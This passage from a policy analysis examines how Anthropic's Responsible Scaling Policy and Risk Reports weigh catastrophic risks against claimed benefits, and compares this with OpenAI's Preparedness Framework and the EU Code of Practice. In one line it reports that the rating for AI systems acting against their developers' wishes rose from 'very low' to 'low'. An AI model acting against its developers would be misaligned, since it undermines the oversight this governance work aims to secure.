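The fourth release makes people less safe, although the series as a whole still looks beneficial. A developer that reported only the total since its first model could use the benefits of earlier models to justify a release that adds risk. If each developer instead claimed a two-point reduction for every model, the claims for five releases would total ten points, which is more than the nine points of risk there were to remove.

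The table may overstate the protection that later models add, because a new model may only do what its predecessor already did. The regulator should therefore ask what each release adds to the protection people already have, and keep one running total of added risk for all developers.

### Anthropic's risk-benefit determination

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* makes the comparison between risks and benefits an explicit part of each Risk Report. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, calls this part the "risk-benefit determination".

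The policy requires much more detail about the risks than about the benefits. For each danger, Anthropic has to describe how the harm could happen, report its tests of the models, list its safeguards and assess the remaining risk. It has to analyse benefits separately only if it judges that industry-wide risk is high and defends its decision partly by pointing to the risk that competitors create anyway. Even then, it may base the analysis on its mission and its contribution to safety research and policy, and it doesn't have to show that any other danger has become smaller.

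Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do next. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if the argument about competitors plays a major part in the decision. So in ordinary cases, the people who judge the evidence also want the company to succeed.

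Anthropic also sets the standard for judging its own models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a change to the company's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers, and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic says its models may give attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. It says it made the change to track the most concerning danger more closely. The new threshold may do that, but an outside body would be better placed to judge whether it does.

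A failed safety argument now has milder consequences at Anthropic. Anthropic (2026) explains that its earlier policy required an "affirmative case", showing how the company had dealt with the risks, for any model that crossed a threshold for automating AI research. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that this was getting harder to establish with confidence. Two weeks later it replaced the policy. GovAI notes that the new version no longer commits Anthropic to making such a case, and no longer implies that the company will pause if it cannot keep the risk acceptable.

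Anthropic promises to delay a sufficiently powerful model if the company has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It also says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases. GovAI thinks stating these limits honestly is better than making a promise the company would not keep, but objects that Anthropic is still largely "grading its own homework".

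### What the Risk Reports say about benefits

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) devotes about four of its roughly 100 pages to benefits. It concludes in two sentences that the company's work passes a "societal cost-benefit test" because the work keeps Anthropic in a position to do things that may be beneficial.

The report describes three kinds of benefit and gives examples of each.

| Claimed benefit | Examples given | What they measure |
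|---|---|---|
| Directing AI to especially useful work | Discounts of 70–75% for nonprofits, and research tools that more than 10,000 scientists used in 28 days | Use of the products |
| Making safety practices cheap enough for others to adopt | Published methods for training models and for blocking misuse | Research output, and some use by others |
| Informing the public and governments | Reports on dangerous abilities, and advice on export controls and California's AI safety law | Activity |

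These are real activities, and the number of scientists is a field measurement, but none of the examples shows that the risk of a catastrophe fell. The claims about safety practices and advice concern the danger from AI itself, so the protection comes from making other companies or governments more careful. To include that protection in the formula, Anthropic would have to estimate how much danger other developers create and how much of that danger its example removes.

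Anthropic has already argued that limited evidence of benefit is enough while the risk is low. It rated all four of its main risks low or very low, and said it might have to rely more on the section about benefits if those ratings rose. This is consistent with a standard of proof that rises with the risk, which would require better evidence of benefit as the ratings worsen.

By August, according to ai.rud.is, the rating for AI systems acting against their developers' wishes had moved from "very low" to "low". Thezvi reports that the conclusion did not change. The benefits he lists from the new report include Project Glasswing, support for some safety laws, published information about the models, and good safeguards. He sees some merit in several of them but says of the conclusion, "They would think that."

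Glasswing is the best supported item on that list because there are counts of the flaws that maintainers have patched. But thezvi notes that the report leaves cyberattacks out of its main categories of risk. Anthropic therefore takes credit for a defensive programme without assessing the risk of cyberattacks as formally as it assesses those categories. To be consistent, the report should either include both the programme and that assessment or leave both out.

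The same report gives figures for the danger from new biological weapons. By thezvi's account, Anthropic multiplied the chances that a group would try to make one, succeed and then use it, and treated 1 in 50 per decade as a high estimate. He thinks some of the inputs are too low, and readers can debate this because Anthropic stated its steps. The benefits he lists come with no such figures, so nobody can check whether they exceed the risk.

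METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of harmful actions by one model (Anthropic, 2025) and later the February report's section on automated research (METR, 2026). Neither review covered the company's case for benefits. Under the current policy, external reviewers must say whether a report contains enough information to assess the risks, but they need not do the same for benefits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review of any section, but thezvi and The Next Web report that it did not do so in August.

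### Whether benefits count in other frameworks

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before the company deploys a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field. For "Critical" capability, it requires safeguards during development as well. An internal group advises the company's leaders, who make the decision. The framework has no test under which a model's benefits can make up for weak safeguards. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable protection, but only if relaxing them does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

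The first version of the framework, which Häggström describes, was also strict about how ratings were combined. OpenAI rated a model in four dangerous fields and used the worst rating as the overall one, so a good result in one field could not make up for a bad one in another.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also concentrates on risk. Developers can use it to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act for models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers who sign the code's safety chapter set criteria in advance for acceptable risk, agree not to proceed if a model fails them, and must justify their decision to the EU's AI Office. The code endorses the precautionary principle for dangers that science cannot yet fully assess, and does not require developers to prove a benefit.

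| Framework | Can benefits justify a risk? | Who judges the evidence | If the safety argument fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Yes, with little required evidence | Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | It has to say so publicly, and delays only in some cases |
| OpenAI's framework | No explicit test | Its leaders, with internal advice | It withholds the model until the safeguards are sufficient |
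| EU Code of Practice | No explicit test | The developer first, then the AI Office | The developer does not proceed, and breaches of the law can lead to fines |

Expected benefits can still influence a decision under a framework that has no test for them. Under the European code, the developer writes its own criteria and might choose a more generous limit for a model it considers valuable. Deciding whether safeguards are "sufficient" under OpenAI's framework also takes judgement. In either case, a belief about benefits could affect the decision without appearing in the written argument, where an outsider could challenge it.

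Anthropic's approach is more open about the comparison, but a regulator would need better evidence to use it. She could require the same details for each benefit that the policy already requires for each danger: how the effect would come about, which tests support it, and how large it is likely to be. She would also need to know whether the benefit could be separated from the risks.
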